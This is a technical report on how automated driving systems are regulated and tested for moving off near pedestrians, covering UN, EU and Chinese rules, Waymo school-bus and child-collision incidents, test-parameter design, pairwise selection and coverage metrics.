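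Regulators mostly leave the choice of situations to the manufacturer and then check its reasons. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators are credible.

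The rules need interpretation on what counts as enough scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, summarises proposals from April and May 2026 for a guidance document. In one, the European Commission proposes judging coverage by operating environment, behavioural competency, type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and says that none of these can document coverage alone. Moving off from a stop would naturally count as a competency, and waiting for a school bus as a rule of the road. In another proposal, on tests of the fallback response (what the ADS does when it cannot continue normally), the Commission encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing sample size. An assessor can also run confirmatory tests of their own choosing, inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond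 it. These tests are probably the best protection against a manufacturer leaving out scenarios it would rather not test.

China relies more on prescribed situations. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 applies from 1 July 2027 to cars, buses and goods vehicles that drive themselves, except for automatic parking. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), the standard follows the UN text but adds requirements for specific scenarios and tests suited to Chinese traffic. Authorities review the company, audit its safety dossier and have a third party run the confirmatory tests. A prescribed list means every manufacturer is tested on the same situations, but each must still argue that its vehicles are safe in situations outside the list.

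EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, takes human driving as its baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the operational design domain (ODD) of the particular system and gives accident statistics as an example. This suits takeoffs, since a shuttle pulling away outside a school encounters very different people from a car pulling away in a motorway jam. The review criticises the regulation for not making clear how a developer should handle aspects of safety that accident statistics do not capture.

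UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver remains responsible. The approval authority uses the manufacturer's declared design to decide what to check in an audit and in track and road tests. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of trajectory in which the vehicle at least partly leaves its lane or direction of travel, so pulling straight ahead at a green light is not a manoeuvre. UN Regulation 159, on warning systems for lorries, focuses on moving off.

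ISO 34502 describes a procedure for identifying critical scenarios, so whether a takeoff gets tested depends largely on what the developer's own analysis finds. The standard accepts either a limit on how often something dangerous may happen or, as at Waymo, a comparison with a careful driver. ISO 34505, from 2025, sets out how to evaluate test scenarios and run the tests. Xinhua's *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released* (2025) reports that China led the work on it.

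### Moving off past a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis repeatedly failed to do this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo explains its recall of 3,067 vehicles, describes taxis that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then set off too early.

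Only some of these cases were takeoffs. In the first case Waymo knows of, on 22 September, the taxi slowed to 5 mph and drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a taxi stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and down its far side, close to children getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

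The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's taxis from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It had been there for some time without causing this problem, but a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking it and have the taxi move off to make room.

Tests like those of 2022 would probably not have caught this, because nobody else did anything surprising, so these were not responder cases, and none of the drives ended in a collision. The mistake comes after the taxi has stopped for the bus, so the test has to continue until the bus has switched off its lights. Waymo found the behavior by monitoring its vehicles in service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company had corrected the software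 in all of them by 17 November and that it refused the school district's request to keep its taxis off the road when children were being picked up and dropped off.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Austin again passed a stopped school bus, this time for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. To cover this case, a tester would need a scenario in which the remote agent gives a wrong answer. The group that wrote the UN rules says their first version does not address remote assistance.

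The taxi should have waited, even though five other cars passed the same bus, because the rules require it to drive as a competent driver would. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

Waymo had long tested how its vehicles respond to pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles when one of its taxis hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between that car and the SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It had dropped off a passenger round the corner and turned into the street, so it was not starting from a standstill. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision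 with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records minor injuries.

Waymo defended its software by comparing it with the reference driver. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the taxi had braked to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that Waymo calculated a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is believable as a claim about reactions, and the difference in speed matters a lot for a child.

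NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the taxi was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NIEON can't be used to judge this because it starts from the speed the taxi had chosen, but a rough calculation can. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Here it took off at least 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared, which is more than the 15² = 225 of a car doing 15 mph. At that speed, the taxi would have stopped before reaching the child if it had begun braking at the same point. A 15 mph limit had ended 40 feet before the place where the taxi hit her.

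The situation was on Waymo's list, but the test measured only the response. To test the choice of speed, a scenario must begin earlier, when the school, the queue of cars and the crossing guard are in view but no child is in the road yet. Similarly, a takeoff test that begins when the pedestrian steps out leaves out the decision to release the brake.

### Ranking five situations

A developer with limited time has to decide what to test first. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) distinguishes fixed rules for how a vehicle must behave from risk-based tests, which weigh how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. The table applies the risk-based approach to a city taxi. Expected harm is the product of exposure (how often the situation arises), difficulty (how often the ADS fails in it) and the chance of a serious injury. The last column is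 the number of failure-free tests needed to rule out the assumed failure rate, again three divided by the rate.

| Situation | Times per million miles | ADS fails in | Serious injury if it fails | Serious injuries per billion miles | Failure-free tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child runs out between stopped cars | 2 | 1 in 20 | 10% | 10 | 60 |
| Driver runs a red light as the taxi enters the junction | 5 | 1 in 50 | 8% | 8 | 150 |
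| Pedestrian steps in front as the taxi moves off | 20 | 1 in 100 | 3% | 6 | 300 |
| Parked car pulls out into the taxi's path | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 6,000 |
| Taxi meets a school bus with its lights flashing | 50 | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 150 |

The numbers are invented, but two rows are tied to other figures. The takeoff row uses the earlier example of one pedestrian in 100,000 takeoffs and assumes two takeoffs per mile. The school-bus row implies one violation per million miles, which is close to the rate in autumn 2025, when Waymo's fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks at roughly two million miles a week.

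Takeoff ranks third, but its position depends on the assumed figures. If the ADS failed in two cases out of 100 instead of one, takeoff would move to the top. For a lorry that seriously injured half the people it hit while moving off, the figure would be 100, far ahead of everything else. The tests are meant to measure the failure rates, so the developer has to guess them at first and rank the situations again when results come in. Exposure also varies. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two Waymo studies of how crash risk changes with time and place. A taxi that works near schools at eight in the morning will meet far more children and buses than the average suggests.

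The school bus ranks last because a child is seldom in the way at the wrong moment. The developer has to test it anyway, since the law does not let a driver accept a small risk to shorten the wait. The parked car ranks fourth but needs by far the most tests, 6,000, because the taxi handles it well almost every time. A developer would probably run those tests in simulation and reserve the test track for the pedestrian at the bumper.

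## Describing a takeoff as test parameters

A test crew can't run a scenario described only as "Pedestrian steps in front as the taxi moves off", though that is enough detail for a ranking. Someone first has to decide how far ahead of the taxi the pedestrian crosses, how fast, from which side and when. Regulators have already made some of these decisions for lorries and buses.

### The test cases in UN Regulation 159

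*UN Regulation No. 159* (2021) covers buses and lorries over 3.5 tonnes, but not cars. It sets requirements for a system that lights a signal for the driver when a pedestrian or cyclist is close in front, while the vehicle stands in gear or drives straight ahead at up to 10 km/h. The signal has to come early because a collision at this range often happens before a driver can react to an alarm. When a collision is imminent, the system gives a second, more urgent warning, at a moment the manufacturer chooses.

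The system has to monitor a zone that begins 0.8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The manufacturer can end the zone at 3.7 metres or at the far edge of the driver's blind spot, but no closer than 1 metre from the vehicle. In a cab with a good forward view, the zone can therefore be very short.

In the crossing tests, the vehicle stands still in gear while a soft dummy passes in front of it. The signal must come on before the dummy is within half a metre of the vehicle's side. A dummy moving at 5 km/h covers that half metre and enters the vehicle's path in about a third of a second.

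| Case | Dummy | Distance ahead | Speed | Comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Child on foot | 0.8 m | 3 km/h | Kerb side |
| 2 | Adult on foot | Far edge of the zone | 3 km/h | Kerb side |
| 3 | Adult cyclist | 0.8 m | 3 km/h | Road side |
| 4 | Adult cyclist | Far edge of the zone | 5 km/h | Kerb side |
| 5 | Adult on foot | 0.8 m | 5 km/h | Road side |
| 6 | Child on foot | Far edge of the zone | 5 km/h | Road side |

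In two further tests, a dummy cyclist is ahead of the vehicle, facing the same way. The vehicle drives up at 10 km/h, stops behind the cyclist and waits at least ten seconds. In one test the cyclist then rides off alone, and in the other the vehicle and cyclist set off together and reach 10 km/h within 5 metres. The signal must stay on throughout the wait, so a system that drops objects once they stop moving would fail.

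These tests leave out much of what happens at a real crossing. The system must work in any light above 15 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit street at night, but the laboratory tests it above 1,000 lux, on a flat, dry surface. Below 15 lux it may switch itself off. The vehicle always points straight ahead, and the rules do not require the sensors to follow the steering in a bend. Each test uses only one dummy. For a stationary vehicle, the requirement covers people moving at 3 to 5 km/h, so it does not cover a pedestrian who has stopped in front of the bumper. No test has the vehicle pull away while someone is crossing, although most of the people killed by lorries moving off in London died this way.

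### Vehicles that nobody on board can drive

A warning light is useless in a vehicle without a driver, so a 2026 amendment, Supplement 3, makes the system compulsory only when a driver is in control (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R159*, 2026). It exempts all vehicles in the new driverless category Y, and those in the new driverless category X that nobody on board can drive manually. Alternative requirements apply if an operator on board can drive the vehicle without using a driver's seat, as with the joystick on Toyota's e-Palette (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R159*, 2026). A shuttle that depot staff can steer only by remote control from outside would be exempt, even though a person then decides when it moves.

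The amendment has almost certainly been adopted but is probably not yet in force. A UN working party approved it in April 2026, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists it for the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the June meeting adopted 92 amendments adapting older rules to automated driving, but does not name them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that 92 proposals were submitted. Governments have six months after the vote to object. Amendments adopted in March were due to take effect on 2 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026), and the same delay would bring Supplement 3 into force in January 2027.

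The general UN rules on automated driving from June 2026 have to cover the hazard for exempt vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these rules apply to cars, lorries and buses. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, No. 185, on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of governments object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

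Under these rules, the manufacturer's safety case has to cover the whole driving task, including moving off with someone in front. An argument written by the manufacturer and reviewed by an authority will replace the fixed distances that a laboratory checks on each vehicle type. That is reasonable, but the old test cases would still make a useful minimum. A developer can run them on an ADS by changing the pass criterion from "the signal comes on" to "the vehicle does not move off".

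Other changes to Regulation 159 matter less here. Supplement 2, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R159* (2022), exempts vehicles that are not ready to drive off. A proposed Supplement 4 would let authorities approve the warning system separately from the vehicle. It was still under review in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R159* (2026).

### Who gets hit if the vehicle does not react

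Regulation 159 supplies distances and walking speeds. To turn them into a takeoff, the test also needs an acceleration. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a covers a distance d in

t = √(2d / a)

A vehicle accelerating from standstill at 1 metre per second squared reaches a person 0.8 metres ahead after 1.26 seconds and one 3.7 metres ahead after 2.72 seconds. A pedestrian needs 3.0 seconds to cross in front of a vehicle 2.5 metres wide at 3 km/h, 2.25 seconds at 4 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 5 km/h. In the table, the pedestrian is assumed to enter the vehicle's path just as the vehicle starts moving, and neither reacts. Each cell gives the vehicle's arrival time and the walking speeds at which it hits the pedestrian.

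| Distance ahead | 0.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 m | 1.79 s: 3, 4 and 5 km/h | 1.26 s: 3, 4 and 5 km/h | 0.89 s: 3, 4 and 5 km/h |
| 1.8 m | 2.68 s: 3 km/h | 1.90 s: 3 and 4 km/h | 1.34 s: 3, 4 and 5 km/h |
| 2.7 m | 3.29 s: none | 2.32 s: 3 km/h | 1.64 s: 3, 4 and 5 km/h |
| 3.7 m | 3.85 s: none | 2.72 s: 3 km/h | 1.92 s: 3 and 4 km/h |

An unreacting vehicle hits the pedestrian in 22 of the 36 combinations. In the other 14, a vehicle with no sensors would pass the test. A cyclist at the same speeds takes longer to clear the path because a bicycle is about 1.8 metres long, and the unreacting vehicle hits the cyclist in 34 combinations.

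Some of these results depend on very small margins. With an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle reaches the fastest pedestrian at 0.8 metres when the pedestrian has less than 2 centimetres left to walk. Real vehicles don't reach full acceleration at once. If the acceleration builds up to 1 metre per second squared over the first second, the vehicle arrives about half a second later than in the table, and a pedestrian walking at 3 km/h who is 3.7 metres ahead gets clear in time. A developer who uses the simple formula to choose test values should therefore check them against a measured takeoff.

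The moment when the pedestrian steps out matters at least as much. With the pedestrian's path 3.7 metres ahead and the vehicle accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, someone walking at 5 km/h is safe if they enter the path when the vehicle starts. If they enter between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds later, the vehicle hits them unless it brakes. With the brakes assumed earlier (0.3 seconds to act, then 7 metres per second squared), it can still stop for anyone who enters up to about 2.2 seconds after the start. In the half second after that, braking once they enter is too late, and the ADS can avoid a collision only if it notices them walking towards its path and waits.

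### Parameters an ADS needs

Regulation 159 holds constant several conditions that an ADS has to cope with. Test lighting should range from full daylight down to about 1 lux, as on an unlit street. Slope should also vary, because on a 5% downhill gradient gravity alone accelerates the vehicle at nearly 0.5 metres per second squared, so it moves as soon as it releases the brake. The amount of dirt on the sensors should vary too. Regulation 159 requires the laboratory to cover a sensor completely and check that the system shuts down, but a lens that is one third covered in slush may keep delivering bad images without any fault message.

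Occlusion means that something hides the pedestrian from the sensors. A developer can express it as the number of seconds for which the pedestrian is visible before entering the path. But this time depends on the parked van, the pedestrian's height and the position of each sensor, and it is easy to choose values that contradict each other. Some researchers therefore specify the relation instead of the numbers. In *TSC2CARLA*, Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues describe a method from the German Aerospace Center for specifying that one road user hides another at some moment, such as a car hiding a cyclist at a junction. A program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy all the stated conditions and produces the concrete scenarios. The researchers tried their prototype on three urban scenarios, so it is too early to say how well it would work for a whole city.

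They also point out a weakness of logical scenarios: a test includes only what its scenario specifies. For example, a second pedestrian will never appear unless someone writes one into the scenario.

The test parameters should also include the cue for starting, because it affects who is likely to be near the vehicle. A taxi may move off because the light has turned green, the car ahead has left, a passenger has closed the door or a remote agent has answered a question. After a drop-off, the person most likely to be at the bumper is the passenger who has just got out.

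The developer also has to choose what triggers the pedestrian dummy to start walking. If the trigger is the vehicle releasing its brake, an ADS that waits two seconds after the green light to let latecomers finish crossing gains nothing, because the dummy also starts later. If the trigger is the light change, the same wait prevents the collision. Tests of braking can use the brake-release trigger, but a test of the decision to go needs the light-change trigger.

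Changing parameter values cannot produce every variation of a scenario. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (Neis and Beyerer, 2024) distinguishes changing a quantity within a maneuver from adding, removing or reordering maneuvers. Changing a parameter value can make a pedestrian walk faster, but a pedestrian who drops their keys, bends down and turns back requires a new sequence of maneuvers, and therefore a new logical scenario.

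Neis and Beyerer also warn about reusing recorded paths, which are tied to the streets where they were recorded. If a developer takes a crossing recorded in front of a car 1.9 metres wide and reuses it with a wider lorry, the pedestrian has to walk further, so the developer must extend the walk or speed it up. They found no systematic check against real driving data of whether such adjustments stay realistic.

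### From 864 tests to 16

The simplest way to get concrete scenarios is a grid, which includes every combination of the chosen parameter values. Four distances, three speeds, two directions, four types of road user, three light levels and three accelerations give 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 864 tests. Adding three slopes, three degrees of occlusion, three of dirt and four starting cues brings the total to 93,312. That many tests are feasible in a simulator but not for a track crew.

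Pairwise selection keeps just enough tests that each value of a parameter appears at least once with each value of every other parameter. The crossing cases in Regulation 159 involve three dummies, two distances, two speeds and two directions, which make 24 combinations. The regulation's six cases contain all 30 pairs of values. The laboratory only has to run two of the six cases and one test of its own choice, and these three tests together can include at most 18 of the 30 pairs.

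For the grid of 864, the minimum is 16 tests, because each of the four distances must be combined with each of the four types of road user, and each test can include only one such pair. The following 16 tests are enough. "Left" and "right" are as seen from the vehicle.

| Test | Distance | Road user | Speed | From | Light | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 m | Child on foot | 3 km/h | Right | 1,000 lux | 0.5 m/s² |
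| 2 | 0.8 m | Adult on foot | 4 km/h | Right | 1 lux | 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.8 m | Child cyclist | 5 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 1 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.8 m | Adult cyclist | 5 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 2 m/s² |
| 5 | 1.8 m | Child on foot | 4 km/h | Right | 15 lux | 1 m/s² |
| 6 | 1.8 m | Adult on foot | 3 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 2 m/s² |
| 7 | 1.8 m | Child cyclist | 5 km/h | Left | 1 lux | 0.5 m/s² |
| 8 | 1.8 m | Adult cyclist | 5 km/h | Left | 1,000 lux | 1 m/s² |
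| 9 | 2.7 m | Child on foot | 5 km/h | Right | 1 lux | 2 m/s² |
| 10 | 2.7 m | Adult on foot | 3 km/h | Left | 1,000 lux | 1 m/s² |
| 11 | 2.7 m | Child cyclist | 3 km/h | Right | 15 lux | 2 m/s² |
| 12 | 2.7 m | Adult cyclist | 4 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 0.5 m/s² |
| 13 | 3.7 m | Child on foot | 4 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 2 m/s² |
| 14 | 3.7 m | Adult on foot | 5 km/h | Left | 15 lux | 0.5 m/s² |
| 15 | 3.7 m | Child cyclist | 4 km/h | Left | 1,000 lux | 2 m/s² |
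| 16 | 3.7 m | Adult cyclist | 3 km/h | Right | 1 lux | 1 m/s² |

Pairwise selection finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, but finds those that need three only by luck. In countries that drive on the right, the headlights of oncoming cars are on the left. In the dark, an ADS might therefore miss a child on foot who comes from the left, but detect adults and cyclists from the left and children from the right. None of the 16 tests contains that combination, but 36 of the 864 in the full grid do.

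Test 14 is the only test with an adult walking at 5 km/h, and that adult is clear of the path two seconds before the vehicle arrives, whether or not the ADS detects them. The developer should either add a seventeenth test with the same adult 0.8 metres ahead or score each test on whether the ADS detected the person as well as whether it hit them.

### Choosing ranges and steps

Parameter ranges should reflect the people and vehicles in the operational design domain. Regulation 159's range of 3 to 5 km/h is reasonable for a healthy walker, but someone with a walking frame may walk at only 2 km/h and take 4.5 seconds to cross. A vehicle that doesn't react would hit them in all twelve combinations of distance and acceleration in the timing table.

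The limit of 3.7 metres is also wrong for an ADS. It comes from a rule about what a driver cannot see, and the danger extends further than that. A vehicle that does not react hits a pedestrian who enters its path at the start if they are closer than

d = a × T² / 2

where T is the time they need to cross. For a pedestrian at 3 km/h, that is 4.5 metres at an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and 9 metres at 2. The grid shows the mistake, because at 3 km/h and either of these accelerations all four distances end in a collision. When every value in a range gives the same result, or the worst result lies at the end of the range, the developer should extend it until the outcome changes.

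Steps that are too wide are harder to notice. At 4 km/h and 1 metre per second squared, the outcome changes at 2.5 metres, between two of the chosen distances, and a developer can see this and add values in between. But suppose the car's body hides a strip of road from 2.1 to 2.4 metres ahead. All 864 tests use distances of 0.8, 1.8, 2.7 or 3.7 metres, so none puts a person in the strip and the tests don't detect the problem. If the developer instead drew each test's distance at random between 0.8 and 3.7 metres, even 16 tests would have an 83% chance of placing at least one person there.

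Smaller steps help only while the added tests provide new information. Borchers and colleagues stress that concrete tests have to differ enough to count as evidence, so they measure the distance between scenarios. Tests with a pedestrian at 0.80 metres and at 0.81 metres are practically the same, unless their outcomes differ. A sensible procedure is to start with coarse steps, halve them wherever neighbouring tests have different outcomes, and then test some random values in the regions where everything passed.

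## Measuring what a test set covers

A developer who keeps halving steps and adding random tests needs a way to decide when to stop. The usual tool is a coverage figure, the share of a defined set of values, situations or behaviors that the tests have reached. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a demanding standard for such figures: two test sets with the same coverage should give roughly the same results. If two teams each reach 80% coverage with different tests, and the ADS fails 2% of one team's tests but 20% of the other's, the coverage figure does not reflect whatever makes the ADS fail. Most measures in use fall short of this standard, and the simplest fall far short.

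### Single values and their combinations

The simplest measure divides each parameter's range into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one test. For parameter j,

C_j = bins tested / bins defined

The average over all parameters, weighted if some matter more than others, gives one overall score. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used this measure in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. They had a language model write code for dangerous situations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran 1,024 tests on CARLA's built-in autopilot.

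| Parameter | Range | Bins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the vehicle | 20 to 50 km/h | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30 to 100 degrees | 8 |
| Distance at the start | 10 to 50 m | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0 to 5 s | 6 |

The tests reached every bin, so the score was 100%. But the bins can be combined in 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 ways, and 1,024 tests can cover at most 6.8% of these combinations. Half of the tests involved another vehicle but no pedestrian or cyclist, and the other 512 can cover at most 3.4%.

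Nine tests are enough for a score of 1.0. The first test uses the lowest value of every parameter, the second uses the next lowest, and so on, and a parameter that runs out of values starts again from its lowest. The autopilot collided in 17.4% of the 512 tests with a pedestrian or cyclist. If each of the nine tests had the same chance of a collision, there would be an 18% chance that all nine passed, and the score would be 1.0 whether they passed or not. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that scenarios written by hand by experts scored only 0.68, but those experts could have reached 1.0 with nine scenarios.

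A stronger measure counts combinations of values. For any number t of parameters,

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur in some test / all possible combinations of t values

Pairwise selection, which produced the 16 takeoff tests, is meant to cover every pair of parameter values, or 100% at t = 2. The table applies the formula to the five parameters above, assuming 512 tests with values drawn at random.

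| Values combined (t) | Possible combinations | Share reached by 512 random tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | 100% |
| 2 | 485 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3,325 | 77% |
| 4 | 11,274 | 20% |
| 5 | 15,120 | 3% |

The 16 takeoff tests contain all 149 possible pairs of values, but at most 320 of the 617 combinations of three (52%) and 16 of the 864 full combinations (2%). A developer could therefore truthfully report coverage of either 100% or 2%. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) notes that most coverage arguments deal with single factors or with combinations of two or three. Combinations of three are about as far as a test set of this size can go. That is enough if no failure needs four conditions at once, but a developer cannot know this in advance.

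Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the critical combinations, such as high speed with little time left before a collision. If 1,024 tests covered 87% of them, there are at most about 1,180 critical combinations, or 8% of the grid. They do not list these combinations, so readers cannot judge whether the other 92% are harmless.

The bigger problem for takeoffs is that the tested ranges exclude them. The vehicle's speed starts at 20 km/h and the distance at 10 metres, so a developer could run all 15,120 combinations without testing a stopped car with a person 2 metres in front of it. Counting bins cannot reveal this gap, because coverage is calculated as a share of the bins the developer listed.

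### Sorting recordings into categories

Engineers measure how much recorded driving covers by sorting it into types of situation and counting the types with at least one example, because the recordings don't come as a grid of values. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene. In *SCOUT*, a project by Stanford University and the automated-vehicle company Nuro, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label scenes faster.

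The researchers started with 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a working fleet, and with 68 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving. A mostly automated expert tool labelled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to fine-tune a general model that processes images and text, which then labelled the remaining 80,000. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software already computes.

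The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed conflicts. On 2,000 scenes labelled by the expert tool, the large model scored 0.84 and SCOUT scored 0.80. SCOUT takes 7 seconds per scene, while the large model takes 69. SCOUT does worst on conflicts with a turning vehicle, missing 28% of them.

For measuring coverage, false alarms are worse than misses. If a type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes but the model wrongly reports it in one scene out of 1,000, the developer counts 90 examples of a situation the fleet has never met. Yildiz and colleagues report how accurate the labels are, but not how many of the 68 types their fleet had encountered.

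SCOUT would probably also miss the most important takeoffs. Its 68 types leave out conflicts that involve only one driver, the category that would most naturally include a car hitting a pedestrian. The researchers selected scenes by signs such as strong braking or a short distance to a collision, and SCOUT relies on the vehicle's own perception. As a result, near misses with people the sensors did not detect may never reach the model.

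### Trees and graphs

Many features of a situation can occur together, and a flat list of types does not show which combinations are missing. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, explain their solution with a car that is about to move off. It waits at a stop sign to turn left while an oncoming car passes and a pedestrian crosses the street that it wants to enter. Three features can vary: whether the car turns, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian crosses. That makes 2³ = 8 classes of scenario. A database that contains only this one scene covers one of the eight, or 12.5%. In general,

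scenario class coverage = classes observed / classes possible

Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible classes, such as overtaking on a road with a single lane. A program then assigns each recording to a class by checking logical formulas. For example, a pedestrian counts as crossing if, at any moment, they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead.

Schallau and colleagues simulated 100 drives of five minutes in CARLA and analysed each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle. This gave them 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. They measured the coverage of these segments with six trees.

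| Features in the tree | Classes observed |
| --- | --- |
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| Everything | 26% |

Every row uses the same data, so a coverage percentage is meaningful only alongside the tree used to calculate it. The segments are also spread very unevenly across the classes. In the fifth row, three quarters of them fall into only 15 of the 175 classes observed.

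The tree is more useful for finding out what is missing. The full tree had 3,702 unseen classes, too many to read through, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a yield sign and heavy traffic. The three maps they used have only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side street, so a different map would have helped far more than extra driving on the same ones.

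The tree can distinguish situations only by the features it includes. By the formula above, a pedestrian 1 metre in front of a stationary car and a pedestrian 9 metres in front of a moving car both count as crossing.

Mühlenstädt and Bause avoid a fixed list of features by representing each moment of traffic as a graph, in which every road user is a point. A line between two points records how far apart they are and whether one follows the other, drives beside it or comes towards it. They defined 18 small patterns by hand, such as a car cutting in at an intersection, and a program searches for these patterns in the graphs. The patterns reached a node coverage of 62%. They give no formula for this, but it presumably means that 38% of the road users belonged to none of the patterns.

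They used the patterns to compare about 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes they simulated in CARLA. A vehicle ahead left the lane at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. One car simply followed another in 31.8% of the real scenes and 42.3% of the simulated ones. A developer can correct such differences by changing how the simulator generates traffic.

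Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network that turns each scene into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. Engineers could use it to look for kinds of scene that are common on real roads but absent from the simulation, without defining any patterns first. So far they have published visualizations of these lists but no measurement of coverage based on them.

The graph method is not yet suited to takeoffs. All 18 patterns describe vehicles, and there is no relation for "crosses in front of". Each network also shows a single moment, whereas a takeoff unfolds over time. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe how to link several moments but concentrate on single ones. They compare simulation with recordings, so they cannot detect a situation that is missing from both. Estimating how many such situations exist is a separate problem.

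### Covering what the system does

None of the measures so far would have changed when Waymo's taxis began to move off past stopped school buses, because the streets and the buses were the same as before. To notice such a change, a developer has to count what the system does:

behavior coverage = behaviors triggered in tests / behaviors the system can show

Suppose an ADS has four states (waiting, creeping forward, driving and emergency stop) and can switch between them in eight ways. If it waits for the pedestrian, creeps forward and then drives off in every test, the test set covers two of the eight switches, or 25%, even if it includes every combination of distance and walking speed. One of the six untested switches is from emergency stop to driving, which the Cruise car made with a woman underneath it. Software testers measure coverage of the branches in a program's code in the same way.

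A system built as one large neural network has no list of states to count, but testers can observe whether it waits or goes and look for the point at which it switches. Li and colleagues calculate this point from how hard the vehicle can brake and accelerate, and place their tests where going is only just safe. They found serious defects in four open-source autopilots, including Apollo and Autoware. Most of the accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do when it switched from approaching cautiously to trying to cross.

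*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes a test generator that starts from the calculated point, varies the parameters around it, then takes smaller steps wherever the car switches from being cautious to going ahead. For a takeoff into a junction, it would vary how far away an approaching cyclist is until it found the distance at which the car stops waiting.

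*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that five of eight open autopilots could handle the hardest cases and still fail easier ones. Such a car might wait correctly for a cyclist two seconds away and then pull out in front of one three seconds away. A few tests at the switching point would be enough if passing the hardest cases guaranteed passing the easier ones, but according to the study, it is doubtful that anyone could guarantee this for a system trained as a single network.

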